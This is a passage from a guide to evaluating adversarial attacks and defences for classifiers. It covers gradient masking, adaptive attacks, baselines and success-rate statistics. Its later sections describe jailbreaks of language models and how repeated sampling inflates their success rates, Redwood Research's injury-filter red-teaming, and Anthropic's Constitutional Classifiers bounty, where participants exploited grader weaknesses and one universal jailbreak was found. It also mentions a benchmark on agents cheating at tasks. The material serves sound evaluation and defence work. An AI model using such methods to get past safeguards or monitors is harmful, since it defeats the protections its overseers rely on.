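| Auto-PGD | 57.28% | 49.37% |
| SDM | 58.79% | 54.43% |
| AutoAttack | 58.70% | 55.10% |
| AutoAttack with SDM replacing Auto-PGD | 59.02% | 55.35% |

MART reduces the error rate by about 8 points when measured with PGD, but by less than 4 when measured with the strongest attack. Weak attacks can thus exaggerate the benefit of a defence as well as its final score, and the size of this exaggeration varies between models. Both networks were also trained on images made with PGD, and Carlini and colleagues caution that testing a model with the attack used to train it tends to overstate robustness.

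On average, SDM came within 0.25 points of AutoAttack with 15–20% of the computation. The reduction is larger on big models. On one from RobustBench, tested on ImageNet photographs, AutoAttack took about 112 hours on one graphics processor and SDM took about 3. AutoAttack lowered accuracy from 78.6% to 29.5%, and SDM lowered it to 29.7%. However, SDM brings back settings that someone has to choose. Liu and colleagues publish recommended values but acknowledge that new kinds of model may need others, so SDM seems better suited to replacing one part of an ensemble than the whole ensemble.

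Some researchers still use weaker tests. Khan, Gehring and Paaßen (2026), in *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training*, tested a new training method with FGSM, PGD and one other gradient attack. Their best digit classifier kept about 52.9% accuracy under PGD at a limit of 0.20, on a scale from 0 to 1, while models without the new training essentially collapsed. The improvement may well be real, but the 52.9% could be much too high. Croce and Hein tested nine digit classifiers, and on all of them Square Attack, which uses no gradients, did at least as well as every gradient attack in AutoAttack.

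### Gradient masking

Adversarial images still existed for the model with oversized scores, but the gradient needed to find them had vanished. A defence causes gradient masking when it stops attacks that need gradients without removing the adversarial inputs.

An early example was defensive distillation, which trains a network on the probabilities another network produces instead of on plain labels. According to Khan and colleagues, its developers reported that it cut the success rate of attacks to 0.5%, but in 2017 Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner presented an attack that succeeded 100% of the time, with or without distillation.

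The following year Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences from a single conference. All nine claimed to withstand white-box attacks, and none came with a mathematical proof. Seven relied on masked gradients. The researchers broke six of these completely and one partly, keeping to the limits that each defence had set for itself. Some of the results:

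| Defence | What spoils the gradient | Accuracy reported | Accuracy after the new attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding (each pixel value becomes a row of ones and zeros) | The output jumps instead of changing smoothly | 50% | 0% |
| The same, plus training on attacked images | The same | 80% | 30% |
| Random resizing and padding of the image | The gradient differs from one run to the next | 32.8% | 0% |
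| PixelDefend (a second model cleans the image first) | The gradient fades away over a very long computation | 46% | 9% |

The marketplace could mask gradients unintentionally. If it compresses each photograph before classifying it, the compression rounds values off, so a tiny change to a pixel usually doesn't affect the compressed image. Athalye and colleagues handled this by using the real compression to compute the classifier's answer, but computing the gradient as if compression left the image unchanged. The resulting gradient is slightly wrong but still good enough for the attack. For random defences, they averaged the gradient over several random draws; for one defence, ten draws per step were enough.

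Uesato and colleagues, discussed in the opening section, attacked models without using their gradients. Their method changes all the pixels at random by a small amount, then by the opposite amount, and compares the model's scores. Averaging many comparisons gives a direction in which to change the image. The method compares points a short distance apart, so it can work where the exact gradient at a single point is zero or misleading. It reduced the accuracy of a defence built on operations without a usable gradient from 15% to 0%.

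They also named the problem "obscurity", defined as the true adversarial risk minus the risk that a particular attack measures. Nobody can compute it exactly, but any better attack gives a lower bound on it. When a better attack cut the accuracy of one of their defences from 75% to 0%, it showed that the earlier attack had missed adversarial changes for at least 75% of the images. The concept suggests asking of any test whether the attack would have found adversarial inputs if the model had them.

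Masking can also make training less effective. A model that combined thermometer encoding with training on attacked images kept 30% accuracy, while one trained on attacked images without the encoding kept about 50% at the same limit. Masking weakened the attack used in training, so the first model didn't learn to resist a stronger one.

### Adaptive attacks

These results persuaded researchers to use adaptive attacks, in which the attacker studies how a particular defence works and designs the attack against it. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, by Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), reports that the share of new defences tested this way rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. They selected 13 recent defences and defeated every one, although almost all had already been tested with adaptive attacks.

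One was k-Winners-Take-All, or k-WTA, which keeps only the largest values in each layer of a network and sets the rest to zero. A tiny change to the image changes which values are kept, and the output jumps. Its developers had run gradient attacks for 20 to 40 steps without repeats, and their black-box test had used adversarial images made on a separately trained copy. Tramèr and colleagues first tried 400 steps of PGD, but the loss swung wildly and the attack succeeded more or less by luck. They then averaged the gradient over 20,000 random points near the image at every step, and accuracy fell from the reported 50.0% to 0.16%. AutoAttack had only reduced accuracy to 18.5% on a model with the same defence, so a standard ensemble of attacks can expose a weak defence and still understate how weak it is.

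Another defence tried to detect altered images by adding random noise and measuring how much the model's scores moved. Its developers reported that it caught 71.4% of attacks. Standard attacks tend to produce images that the model either classifies with unusually high confidence or misclassifies by a narrow margin, and both stand out. Tramèr and colleagues instead altered each image so that its scores matched those of an ordinary image from a different category. The detector then caught 17% of the altered images. When they also averaged over the noise, it caught none, even though it flags some ordinary images by mistake.

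The successful attacks were simpler than the ones in the original papers. The original evaluators had the tools but had not understood why each defence stopped the usual attack. No single strategy worked on all 13 defences, and Tramèr and colleagues concluded in 2020 that adaptive attacks always need fitting to the defence by hand. *The Attacker Moves Second* later found a similar weakness in defences for language models, most of which failed once the attacks took account of how the defences worked.

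The word "adaptive" in a report is therefore weak evidence on its own that the attack was strong enough. It is stronger evidence if the report explains what the team thought might break the defence, what it tried and what happened.

### Signs of a weak attack

Some results are impossible, or nearly so, if an attack is working properly. Anyone with the numbers can look for them:

| Result | What it implies |
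|---|---|
| A black-box attack succeeds where the white-box attack fails | The white-box attack is missing changes that exist, probably because of gradient masking |
| One large step does better than many small ones | The longer search is getting stuck |
| Doubling the steps still raises the success rate | The team stopped too early |
| More steps change nothing and accuracy stays high | The attack has either finished or got stuck; a different loss or method is needed to tell |
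| A larger limit does not raise the success rate | The attack is failing, since it could still use every smaller change |
| An unlimited change does not reach 100% success | The attack or its code is faulty |
| Random search finds changes that gradients miss | The gradients are a poor guide, and the attack needs another way to search |

Several defences showed these signs in their own papers. The thermometer encoding paper reported 80% accuracy against its white-box attack and 67% against images made on a different model. An attacker with full access can always use those images, so the white-box figure could not have been right.

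The test with unlimited changes works because the attacker can replace the knife with a teapot that the classifier is known to pass. A limit of half the pixel range already lets the attacker turn every image the same plain grey, so no classifier can do better than guessing. One of the 13 defences, a classifier built on generative models, had kept some accuracy on handwritten digits at that limit. Tramèr and colleagues brought its accuracy below 50% by trying a few thousand random changes per image. This worked because the model's output was partly random. It misclassified even unaltered images 5–10% of the time, so an attacker could resubmit the same image until the model misclassified it.

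Random search is easy to try, and Carlini and colleagues suggest testing a few hundred thousand random changes on each of about a hundred images. They also advise checking the results on individual images, because the black-box attack may do better on a group of them even when the white-box attack does better on average.

Passing all these checks does not prove that a defence is free of gradient masking. In *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) criticise researchers for treating five such signs, taken from Athalye and colleagues, as a sufficient test. They studied defences that add random noise inside the network and concluded that masking can occur without the usual signs. Randomness also tends to defeat black-box attacks, which removes the most useful comparison in the table.

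A more direct check is to run the attack on a model it should be able to break. Carlini and colleagues recommend removing the defence and confirming that the attack succeeds, fixing any random choices to a single value and trying again, and testing a newly written attack on a defence that others have already broken. If the attack also fails on these easier targets, its failure against the real target is no evidence of robustness.

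The marketplace's team could apply all of this to the 50 images that the classifier still caught after the attack. Suppose that Square Attack, run within the same limits, evades the classifier on 12 of them. Measured robust accuracy drops from 5% to 3.8%, and the team learns that its gradient attack missed evasions that were possible within those limits. The team should find out why and rerun the gradient attack on the other 38 images before reporting a figure. It should also report the loss, step size, number of steps and restarts that produced the figure.

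## Comparing the result with baselines that were actually run

The marketplace's gradient attack evaded the classifier on 900 of the 950 images (94.7%) that the classifier had originally caught. To judge the attack, the team needs baselines, which are results to compare its own with. If random specks on the photographs worked just as often, the classifier would be fragile, but the gradient attack would have no advantage over them. A baseline counts as implemented if the team ran it under the same conditions instead of copying a figure from another paper.

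Arp and colleagues list missing or weak baselines among ten common pitfalls of machine learning in security. *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* (2026), a guide for researchers, repeats the list.

### What each baseline isolates

A good baseline differs from the new result in one respect only, so that any gap between them has one likely cause.

| Baseline | What the comparison shows |
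|---|---|
| No attack | How many errors the attack caused, apart from ordinary mistakes |
| Random noise of the same size | Whether the choice of change matters, or only its size |
| The classifier without its defence | What the defence gains and what it costs |
| An earlier attack | What the new attack adds |
| An earlier defence | What the new defence adds |
| A simple rule or filter | Whether the job needs a learned classifier |
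| The process now in use, such as human review | Whether replacing it would be an improvement |

Researchers often don't compare their models with a simple rule. Arp and colleagues recommend running traditional methods and simple models alongside complex ones, because needless complexity adds overhead and gives attackers more to target. They also suggest using automated machine learning, software that chooses and tunes a model by itself, to find a decent baseline. The marketplace could try a rule that holds back every kitchenware listing from an account less than a week old, which altering pixels would not affect. The team would have to count both the permitted and the banned listings the rule holds back.

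To compare the classifier with human review, the team could mix the altered images with permitted ones and show them to reviewers without saying which are which. The reviewers would probably recognise most of the knives, since the images have to be recognisable to buyers. But reviewing 10 million listings a month at five seconds each would take about 14,000 hours, the work of nearly 90 full-time reviewers. The comparison should therefore include cost as well as detection rate.

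### Random noise

Suppose random noise within the same limit of 8 steps per pixel evades the marketplace classifier on 19 of the 950 images, or 2%. Then nearly all of the attack's success comes from the particular changes it found.

Adversarial attacks normally succeed far more often than random changes do. In *How adversarial attacks can disrupt seemingly stable accurate classifiers*, Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2024) attacked ResNet50, a widely used image classifier, and could fool it on 94.2% of the ImageNet photographs they tested. They then tried 2,000 random changes on each of the vulnerable images, up to ten times as large as the smallest successful attack they found. At least one random change fooled the classifier on only 2.5% of these images.

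The reason is the number of directions in which an image can change. A 224 by 224 pixel photograph in three colours consists of 150,528 numbers. A random change typically moves it in any one direction by 1/√150,528, or about 1/388, of the change's total length. If the classifier fails only beyond a certain distance in one direction, a random change ten times as long as the attack's covers less than 3% of that distance. This is a simplification, since real classifiers have many weak directions. Sutton and colleagues prove that for an image near a flat boundary between two categories, the chance that a random change crosses it shrinks exponentially as the number of dimensions grows. On the much smaller CIFAR-10 images, random changes ten times as large as the attack's fooled two-category classifiers on about 41% of the vulnerable images.

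Good accuracy on noisy images is therefore very weak evidence of resistance to attack. *How Worst-Case Are Adversarial Attacks?* (Rossolini, 2026) examined the reverse inference. Engineers sometimes use attacks to test how a model handles accidental disturbances, assuming that a model that fails under attack is also at risk from noise of the same size. For a ResNet-50 classifier, even 700,000 random tries per image produced far fewer errors than the attacks did, except when the size limit was large.

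Rossolini also tested noise that leans towards the attack's change:

noise = κv + z, rescaled to the size of the attack

Here z is pure random noise, v is the direction of the attack's change, and κ sets how strongly the noise leans that way. At κ = 0 the noise is purely random, and at very large κ it is almost the attack itself. As a reference point, Rossolini used the fourth root of the number of pixel values, about 19 for ImageNet. The lean is then slight: the cosine of the angle between the noise and the attack is about 0.05, where 0 means a right angle and 1 the same direction. The table shows results for ResNet-50 at a limit of 8/255:

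| Attack | Success of the attack | Success of noise leaning towards it |
|---|---|---|
| PGD, 20 steps | 100% | 3.1% |
| FGSM, a single step | 90.9% | 14.4% |
| DN, which Rossolini designed to find weaknesses that noise might reach | 99.5% | 17.8% |

PGD is the strongest of the three attacks by the usual measure, but its results are the least useful for predicting how a classifier handles noise. It finds very narrow weak spots that a slightly different change would miss. The weak spots FGSM finds tend to be broader, probably because it is too crude to find many of the narrow ones. A team concerned about accidental failures should therefore test noise directly, or at least not rely on the success rate of its strongest attack.

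Under slightly leaning noise, the images most at risk were mostly ones the classifier was already unsure about. Sending low-confidence images to a person might therefore help against accidents, but an attacker can also fool the classifier on images it classifies with confidence.

"The same size" also needs a definition. Rossolini scaled the noise so that its largest pixel change matched the attack's. In this kind of noise, most pixel values move by less than 2 of the allowed 8 steps, while PGD typically pushes many of them to the limit. Moving every pixel value by the full 8 steps, up or down at random, would be a harsher baseline. The number of tries also matters, because one random change per image estimates how often an accident would cause an error, while keeping the most damaging of many is a crude attack. The marketplace's report should state how the noise was scaled and how many tries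 each image got next to the 2%.

### The classifier without its defence

Suppose the marketplace considers smoothing each photograph before classifying it. The team tests the classifier with and without smoothing on the same 1,000 banned images, with each threshold set to flag 0.1% of permitted goods:

| | Without smoothing | With smoothing |
|---|---|---|
| Caught, no attack | 950 | 930 |
| Caught under attack | 50 | 130 |

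Smoothing more than doubles the number caught in the bottom row, but it also lets through 20 more of every 1,000 unaltered banned images, which someone who saw only that row would miss. If q is the share of banned listings that come from attackers this capable, smoothing helps when 0.08q is greater than 0.02(1 − q), that is, when q is above 20%. Losses of this kind are common, and training on attacked images also lowered ordinary accuracy in the tests by Eykholt and colleagues.

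The team has to attack each version separately. If it reused the 900 images that evaded the original classifier, smoothing might stop many of them only because the attack had not taken smoothing into account. Comparisons with earlier defences need the same care, because a weak attack can exaggerate a new defence's advantage over an older one, as it did for the training method MART.

### Why copied figures mislead

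Suppose the team wants to claim that its attack improves on an older one, and the older attack's paper reports a 60% success rate. Subtracting gives a gain of about 35 points. The team then runs the older attack itself, first with the paper's own classifier and settings, and changes one thing at a time:

| Test of the older attack | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Figure in its paper | 60% |
| Rerun with the paper's classifier, images and settings | 61% |
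| Limit raised from 4 to 8 steps per pixel | 79% |
| Computing budget raised to that of the new attack | 85% |
| Marketplace's classifier and images | 90% |

On the marketplace's 950 images, the older attack succeeds on 855 and the new one on 900, a gain of about 5 percentage points. The other 30 points of the apparent improvement came from differences between the two tests. The smaller gain may still matter, since the new attack fails on 50 images and the older one fails on 95.

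Mismatches like these are common in published work. Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2024), in *AttackBench*, found that papers on new attacks compared them with older ones using different models, code and computing budgets. The measures differ too. Some papers give the success rate at a fixed limit and others the median size of the change needed. A median of 5/255 means that half the attacks succeed within that limit, but it doesn't give the success rate at 8/255. (Even two success rates may have different denominators.)

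Cinà and colleagues reran 102 implementations of 20 attacks on the same models and images, with the same cap on computation. Only a few attacks beat the rest consistently. The researchers scored each one by how close it came to the best result that any of them achieved:

score = (A₀ − A) / (A₀ − A*)

A is the area under the curve of the model's accuracy against the limit on changes, so a stronger attack gives a smaller area. A* is the area using the smallest successful change from any attack for each image, and A₀ is the area if no attack succeeded. For example, with A₀ = 9, A* = 2 and A = 5.5, the score is 3.5/7, or 50%.

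By this measure, implementations of the same attack gave very different results. *Evaluating the Evaluators* reports that Auto-PGD, part of the standard AutoAttack test, scored 90.9% on CIFAR-10 in one software library and 26% in another. Such differences often come from details like the loss or the number of restarts. Cinà and colleagues also found five programming errors in the attacks they tested, some of which stopped an attack from finishing.

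Because a baseline's code may be faulty, the first step is to reproduce the original figure, as in the second row of the marketplace's table. Had the rerun given 30% instead of 61%, the team would have had to look for a mistake before comparing anything. If it found none, it should then have reported both figures and released its code so that others could check it.

### Equal budgets and equal tuning

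Two attacks with the same number of steps can use different amounts of computation. At each step, PGD needs a forward pass to compute the classifier's answer and a backward pass to compute the gradient. One hundred steps therefore take about 200 passes, and ten restarts raise this to 2,000. Some attacks also search for good settings within each step. Cinà and colleagues put a counter around each model that recorded every pass and stopped the attack at a set limit. They then kept the best altered image the attack had found, because many programs return the last one even if an earlier one was better.

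Unequal tuning is harder to see in a published result. A team may try 50 settings of its own attack and run the older one at its defaults, which someone else chose for a different model. At the marketplace, the extra tuning could account for the whole 5-point gain. If the team also picked the best of the 50 settings on the same 950 images used for the final score, some of the gain may be luck. The team should tune both attacks on separate images, with the same number of trials for each.

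A real attacker with full access could run all 50 settings on every image and keep whichever worked. That is a legitimate attack, but it takes 50 times as much computation, and the older attack should get the same amount. *Claudini* (2026), a study of automated attack research, gave each of 25 earlier methods 100 tuning trials and compared all methods under a fixed computing budget.

Equal treatment matters when the claim is that one attack or defence is better than another. If the team only wants the tightest upper bound on the classifier's robust accuracy, it can run every attack with as much computation as it has available, and the bound will still be valid.

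### When a baseline cannot be run

Sometimes a team can't run a baseline because its developers haven't released their code, a company has withdrawn the model, or human review of every image would cost too much. The team should say which baseline is missing and why. It can still quote the published figure in a separate column, along with the model, images, limit, budget and success criterion used to obtain it, but it shouldn't subtract that figure from its own.

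A partial baseline is often possible. Reviewers could look at 100 of the altered images instead of all 950. If the older attack's code is missing but its paper also reports PGD's result on the same model, the team can run PGD on the marketplace's classifier and compare each attack with PGD. If the older attack beat PGD by 3 points in its paper and the new one beats PGD by 8 points on the marketplace's classifier, this is weak evidence that the new attack is better, because the gap between two attacks can vary greatly from model to model.

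Providers of online models may update them without notice, so the team should run the baseline and the new attack in the same period and record the dates and model versions. A baseline from last year may have been run against a different classifier with the same name.

### A filter for injuries in stories

*Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022), from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, has some unusually careful baselines and one misleading comparison. The researchers trained a classifier to detect injuries in fiction. A language model read three sentences of a story and wrote a fourth, and the classifier blocked the new sentence if it introduced an injury. The goal was a filter that almost never let an injury through.

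The researchers compared four classifiers. They trained the first only on ordinary story data. For the second, they added texts that people had written to fool the classifier, and for the third, they added automatic paraphrases of those texts. For the fourth, they also added texts that people had rewritten using a software tool that suggested replacement words likely to lower the classifier's score.

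The researchers trained each of the four classifiers on 166,210 labelled examples, removing an ordinary example for every adversarial one they added. They trained each classifier 25 times with different settings, kept the best run, and set every threshold by the same rule. For testing, they assigned each contractor a random classifier each day without revealing which one, so that contractors put about the same effort into attacking each classifier. Other contractors checked that each successful text described an injury.

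In a smaller experiment, contractors attacked the first and last classifiers both with and without the tool. The table gives the average number of minutes they needed to find a failure:

| Classifier | Without the tool | With the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary data only | 20 | 13 |
| All adversarial examples added | 44 | 26 |

The tool made contractors 1.5 to 1.7 times as fast, and the added training roughly doubled the time they needed. A reader could not have separated these two effects if given only the time with neither (20 minutes) and the time with both (26 minutes).

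The final classifier also caught most of the texts that contractors had written to fool the earlier ones, but contractors could still take 26 minutes to write a new text that fooled it. The first result alone would have made the training look more successful than it was.

The training made no measurable difference on ordinary stories. The four classifiers missed 2, 3, 2 and 2 of the 2,447 injurious examples. About 2.5% of unfiltered story continuations contained an injury. The first classifier cut this to an estimated 0.003% and the last to 0.002%, a difference too small to confirm with this test. Almost all of the improvement therefore came from an ordinary classifier with a very strict threshold, which also rejected about a quarter of harmless examples.

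The post that announced the results on 5 May 2022 made a misleading comparison between the tool and random sampling. Redwood Research estimated that finding one failure of the first classifier by random sampling would take 30,000 labelled examples and cost about $10,000. A contractor with the tool needed 13 minutes, at a cost of about $8, so the post called the tool about 1,000 times cheaper. Random testing is very inefficient, but most of the saving came from having a person look for failures on purpose. A reader objected that contractors without the tool would also find failures far faster than random sampling would. One of the researchers agreed and said follow-up experiments had shown a speed-up of about two times.

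In September 2022, Redwood Research wrote in a second post that the tone of the first had been too positive. One researcher had since used the tool to write a passage in about 40 minutes in which a character plainly dies. The classifier put the chance of an injury at 0.10%, low enough to let the passage through. Redwood also suggested that much of the measured gain came from the classifier learning to recognise the style of these particular attacks. If so, the increase from 13 to 26 minutes may not carry over to attackers who work differently. Even if it does, an extra 13 minutes per failure is far from the project's original aim of a system that never produced an injury.

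## Reading the success rates and their uncertainty

Redwood Research measured its classifiers by how many minutes people took to find a failure. Most red teams report an attack success rate instead. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) argues that many comparisons of these rates have no sound basis, so an attack that succeeds 65% of the time may not be better than one that succeeds 40% of the time.

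Chouldechova and colleagues compare the problem to a medical trial in which 65% of patients survive on a new drug and 40% on the old one. Doctors can use these percentages to estimate how future patients will fare, as well as to describe the patients in the trial. But the percentages would be useless for choosing a drug if the 65% measured survival after two years and the 40% measured survival after three. No reasonable medical study would make that comparison, but they find that red-team studies often do something similar.

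Two proposed conditions together make a comparison of success rates meaningful. Conceptual coherence requires that the two rates estimate quantities worth comparing. Measurement validity requires that each rate estimates its quantity well. To meet these conditions, a team has to define what counts as a success and which targets its test set represents. Collecting more data does not help if either condition fails.

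### One answer against 392

Their main example of unlike quantities involves two jailbreaks, which are ways of prompting a language model to get past its safeguards. A study of one, Generation Exploitation, reported that it worked on 89% of harmful requests, compared with 31% for an older method, GCG. But GCG got one answer per request, while Generation Exploitation got 392 and a scoring program picked the most promising one. The 89% is roughly the share of requests for which at least one of the 392 answers was harmful.

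If each answer has a chance p of being harmful and the answers are independent, the chance of at least one harmful answer in K tries is

1 − (1 − p)^K.

If each attempt has a p = 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in K = 392 independent attempts is 98%. Repeating a request can therefore raise the success rate of almost any jailbreak, as long as the model's answers vary.

Chouldechova and colleagues sent 160 supposedly harmful requests to Llama 2 7B, an older open model, 50 times each without any jailbreak. For 83% of the requests, at least one answer counted as a success. An earlier study of 17 jailbreaks on the same model reported a success rate of 88% for the best one and below 60% for most of the others. The two studies used different judges of success, so their results are not strictly comparable. Still, a new jailbreak that gets many tries should have to do better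 than repeating the request without a jailbreak.

### What repetition does to a 1% rate

How much repetition helps depends on whether all targets are a little weak or a few are very weak. Suppose that a photograph of a banned item gets past the marketplace classifier 1% of the time, averaged over all items. The table shows the share of items that get past at least once, if attempts on the same item are independent:

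| Where the weakness lies | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every item gets past 1% of the time | 1% | 9.6% | 63.4% |
| One item in 10 gets past 10% of the time, the rest never | 1% | 6.5% | 10.0% |
| One item in 100 always gets past, the rest never | 1% | 1% | 1% |

Every row has the same single-attempt success rate, so that rate can't show which row applies. For a given average, the chance of at least one success is highest when the classifier is equally weak on every item, so 63% is the ceiling for 100 independent attempts. A seller who learns from each failure could exceed it. To find out which items the classifier is weak on, the team has to attack the same items repeatedly and report the number of successes for each.

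Real attempts differ widely in their chance of success. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests by Gray Swan, which also runs red-teaming competitions, covers 5.7 million messages sent by 4,508 people to 26 models. The messages broke a model's safeguards 2.8% of the time. People sent an average of about 1,260 messages each, so if everyone had sent that many and every message had the same independent 2.8% chance, practically everyone would have succeeded at least once. Only 1,179 people (26%) did, with an average of 133 breaks each. Some of the others probably sent only a few messages, but differences in skill and in the choice of model must matter too. The success rate could accurately be reported as either 2.8%, counting messages, or 26%, counting people.

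### Correcting for an imperfect judge

Even two rates that count the same thing may be poor measurements if the test set is flawed. The 160 requests came from the study of 17 jailbreaks, and each was meant to break the usage rules of major AI companies. Models complied with 31% to 52% of them without any attack, but not all of the requests clearly broke those rules. One asked how the paid subscriptions of adult websites work. Of the ten requests about political activities, Chouldechova and colleagues judged that answering one would clearly break OpenAI's policy, answering two clearly would not, and the other seven were borderline.

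The judge that decides whether an attack worked can also be wrong. It is often another language model, because people can't read millions of answers. Let a be the true success rate, TPR the share of real successes that the judge recognises (its sensitivity) and FPR the share of failed attacks that it wrongly counts as successes. The expected observed rate is

observed = TPR·a + FPR·(1 − a),

and solving for a gives

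a = (observed − FPR) / (TPR − FPR).

Suppose a judge with 90% sensitivity and an 8% false positive rate labels 10% of attempts as successes. The true success rate is then about (0.10 − 0.08) / (0.90 − 0.08), or 2.4%. Out of 1,000 attempts, about 24 succeeded, and the judge labelled 22 of them correctly. It also labelled 78 of the 976 failures as successes, for a total of 100.

The correction is only as accurate as the estimate of the judge's errors. If the 8% came from 16 mistakes on 200 failed attacks, the judge's real false-positive rate could plausibly be anywhere from 5% to 13%, which would put the corrected success rate between 6% and zero. When successes are this rare, it is better to have people check all 100 answers the judge marked as successes, plus a sample of the other 900 to estimate how many successes the judge missed.

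Judge errors also accumulate when a team makes many attempts per target and counts a target as broken if any attempt succeeds. If the judge has an 8% false positive rate and its errors are independent, a team making ten attempts per target would count about 57% of targets as broken even if no attack had worked.

Using the same judge for two models does not make the comparison fair, because the judge may make different mistakes on each. In an example by Chouldechova and colleagues, attacks truly succeed half the time on both models, and the judge classifies 80% of each model's answers correctly. But the judge has 76% sensitivity and a 16% false positive rate on one model, and 90% and 30% on the other, so the expected measured success rates are 46% and 60%. Chouldechova and colleagues also mention a real case in which two judges frequently mistook a safe behaviour of Claude 2.1 for a harmful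 one and rarely made that mistake with other models. They recommend measuring the judge's errors separately for each model and type of attack.

### Confidence intervals

A success rate measured on a sample also varies by chance. For a rate p measured on n independent targets, an approximate 95% confidence interval is

p ± 1.96·√(p(1 − p)/n).

The marketplace's 900 evasions out of 950 give a success rate of 94.7% ± 1.4 percentage points, or 93.3% to 96.2%. If the team repeated the test many times on new images from the same source, about 95% of the intervals calculated this way would contain the underlying rate. The interval accounts for random variation in which images the team drew, but not for a stronger attack or a faulty judge. The formula is also unreliable when there are very few successes or failures, and exact methods are safer in those cases.

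Comparing two attacks on the same images requires a slightly different calculation. The older attack from the previous section succeeded on 855 of the 950 images, 45 fewer than the new one. Suppose the new attack alone succeeded on 60 images and the older one alone on 15. The attacks had different outcomes on only these 75 images, and the difference in their success rates is 4.7 ± 1.8 percentage points. Treating the results as if they came from separate sets of images would widen the margin to ± 2.4 points. Readers can't calculate the narrower margin if a report gives only the two totals.

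The formula for the interval also assumes that the results are independent. If the 950 images show only 190 items, photographed five times each, then a classifier that misses one photograph of a knife will probably miss the other four. A standard adjustment replaces n with

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ),

where m is the number of photographs per item and ρ is the correlation between results for the same item. With m = 5 and ρ = 0.5, the 950 images carry as much information as about 317 independent ones, and the margin grows from 1.4 to 2.5 points.

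*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes a Gray Swan benchmark that measures how often AI agents cheat at ordinary tasks. The benchmark uses 25 scenarios and repeats each variant five times. The repeats make the result more precise for those scenarios but add little information about how the agents would behave in others.

### When no attack succeeds

If a team makes 300 attempts and none succeeds, the formula above gives 0% ± 0, which is clearly wrong. A better approach is to ask how high the true rate could be without making 300 straight failures too surprising. The chance of n failures in a row is (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5% and solving gives

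p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n,

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. This is the rule of three. For 300 independent attempts, the 95% upper bound is about 1%. If the 300 attempts were 60 different prompts run five times each, with the same result every time, the bound would be 5%.

A bound of 1% may still be too weak. Among 10,000 further attempts of the same kind, it allows for about 100 successes.

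The rule-of-three bound also applies only to attempts of the same kind as those tested. If the team took its 300 prompts at random from a collection of known jailbreaks, the bound covers the rest of that collection. An attacker who adapts reads the refusals, drops what failed and changes the approach, so the next attempt doesn't come from that collection. Failed attempts in the original test, however many there were, don't limit the success rate of a method the test didn't include. The rule of three is still useful for describing how much testing a team did, and it can bound the risk of accidental failures if the test inputs resemble those in actual use.

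### Moving the threshold

All these rates hold for one threshold. Suppose the marketplace tries stricter thresholds and repeats the white-box attack at each:

| Permitted goods flagged | Permitted listings flagged per month | Banned goods missed, no attack | Banned goods missed under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 9,990 | 5% | 95% |
| 1% | 99,900 | 2% | 80% |
| 5% | 499,500 | 1% | 55% |

Moving from the top row to the middle row catches 300 more of the month's 10,000 banned listings if nobody attacks. It also flags about 90,000 more permitted listings, or 300 for each extra banned one. If every banned listing came from an attacker with full access, the change would catch 1,500 more, with 60 false alarms for each. Neither ratio is obviously acceptable, and whether the change is worthwhile depends on what happens to a flagged listing and how many sellers can carry out the attack.

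The team has to rerun the attack for each row. Many attacks stop as soon as the score falls below the threshold, so their images score just under it, and even a slightly lower threshold would catch many of them. But an attacker facing the lower threshold would continue for longer.

Classifiers that only alert a reviewer can tolerate more false alarms than those that block. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor at the AI company Anthropic in which the language model Claude assesses each of its own conversations for misuse. At a false-positive rate of 1%, the monitor flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier had flagged, and 94% of the high-priority ones. Flagging one harmless conversation in a hundred is manageable if the system ranks flags by priority for review, but a chatbot that refused that many would annoy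 many people. The 78% measures agreement with another classifier, so harmful conversations that the stronger classifier missed do not count against the monitor.

### "No universal jailbreak found"

Anthropic's tests of its Constitutional Classifiers show how much results can depend on the exact system tested and the exact definition of success. Anthropic trains these safety classifiers, one for requests and one for answers, on examples generated from written rules about permitted and forbidden content. For *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) invited 405 people to attack a prototype and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, one that works across a wide range of harmful tasks. Participants tried to get the model to answer ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Full success required a single strategy that got answers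 to all ten, with at least half the detail a model without safeguards would give.

About 183 people actively participated over what Anthropic says was two months. Sharma and colleagues estimate that they spent 4,720 hours, with a 90% interval from 3,242 to 7,417, so the abstract's figure of over 3,000 hours is at the cautious end of the range. None of the 113 reports answered all ten questions, and nine answered more than six. Under a stricter standard, which required about as much detail as the unguarded model gave, no single report answered more than five questions, and the best participant answered six across several reports.

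This was a good result for the prototype, but the prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, which made it undeployable. Sharma and colleagues also report low overhead, with 0.38 percentage points more refusals and 23.7% more computing, but for a later version with different rules, covering only chemical weapons. That version refused over 95% of automated jailbreak attempts, compared with 14% without classifiers, but the 183 people never attacked it. The "no universal jailbreak" and "0.38%" results therefore come from different systems. The 0.38-point increase also represents only 19 of the 5,000 sampled conversations, so its margin of error is nearly 0.2 points.

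The grading was imperfect too. An automated grader compared each answer with a list of expected details, and Sharma and colleagues found that the most successful reports mainly exploited weaknesses in the grader. Long answers scored points for their length, and some answers addressed a more innocent version of the question. One apparent universal jailbreak relied on a software error that let text through after the classifier had flagged it. When the researchers reran a sample of the participants' prompts on a model with no safety training, only about 16% succeeded, because many prompts had lost the harmful part of the question. The comparable figure with both classifiers was 0.5%, which should be judged against that 16% baseline.

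Anthropic then opened a demonstration version with eight questions to the public for a week in February 2025. The 339 active participants had more than 300,000 interactions with it. The system held for five days, but four people eventually got through all eight levels, and Anthropic judged that one of them had found a true universal jailbreak.

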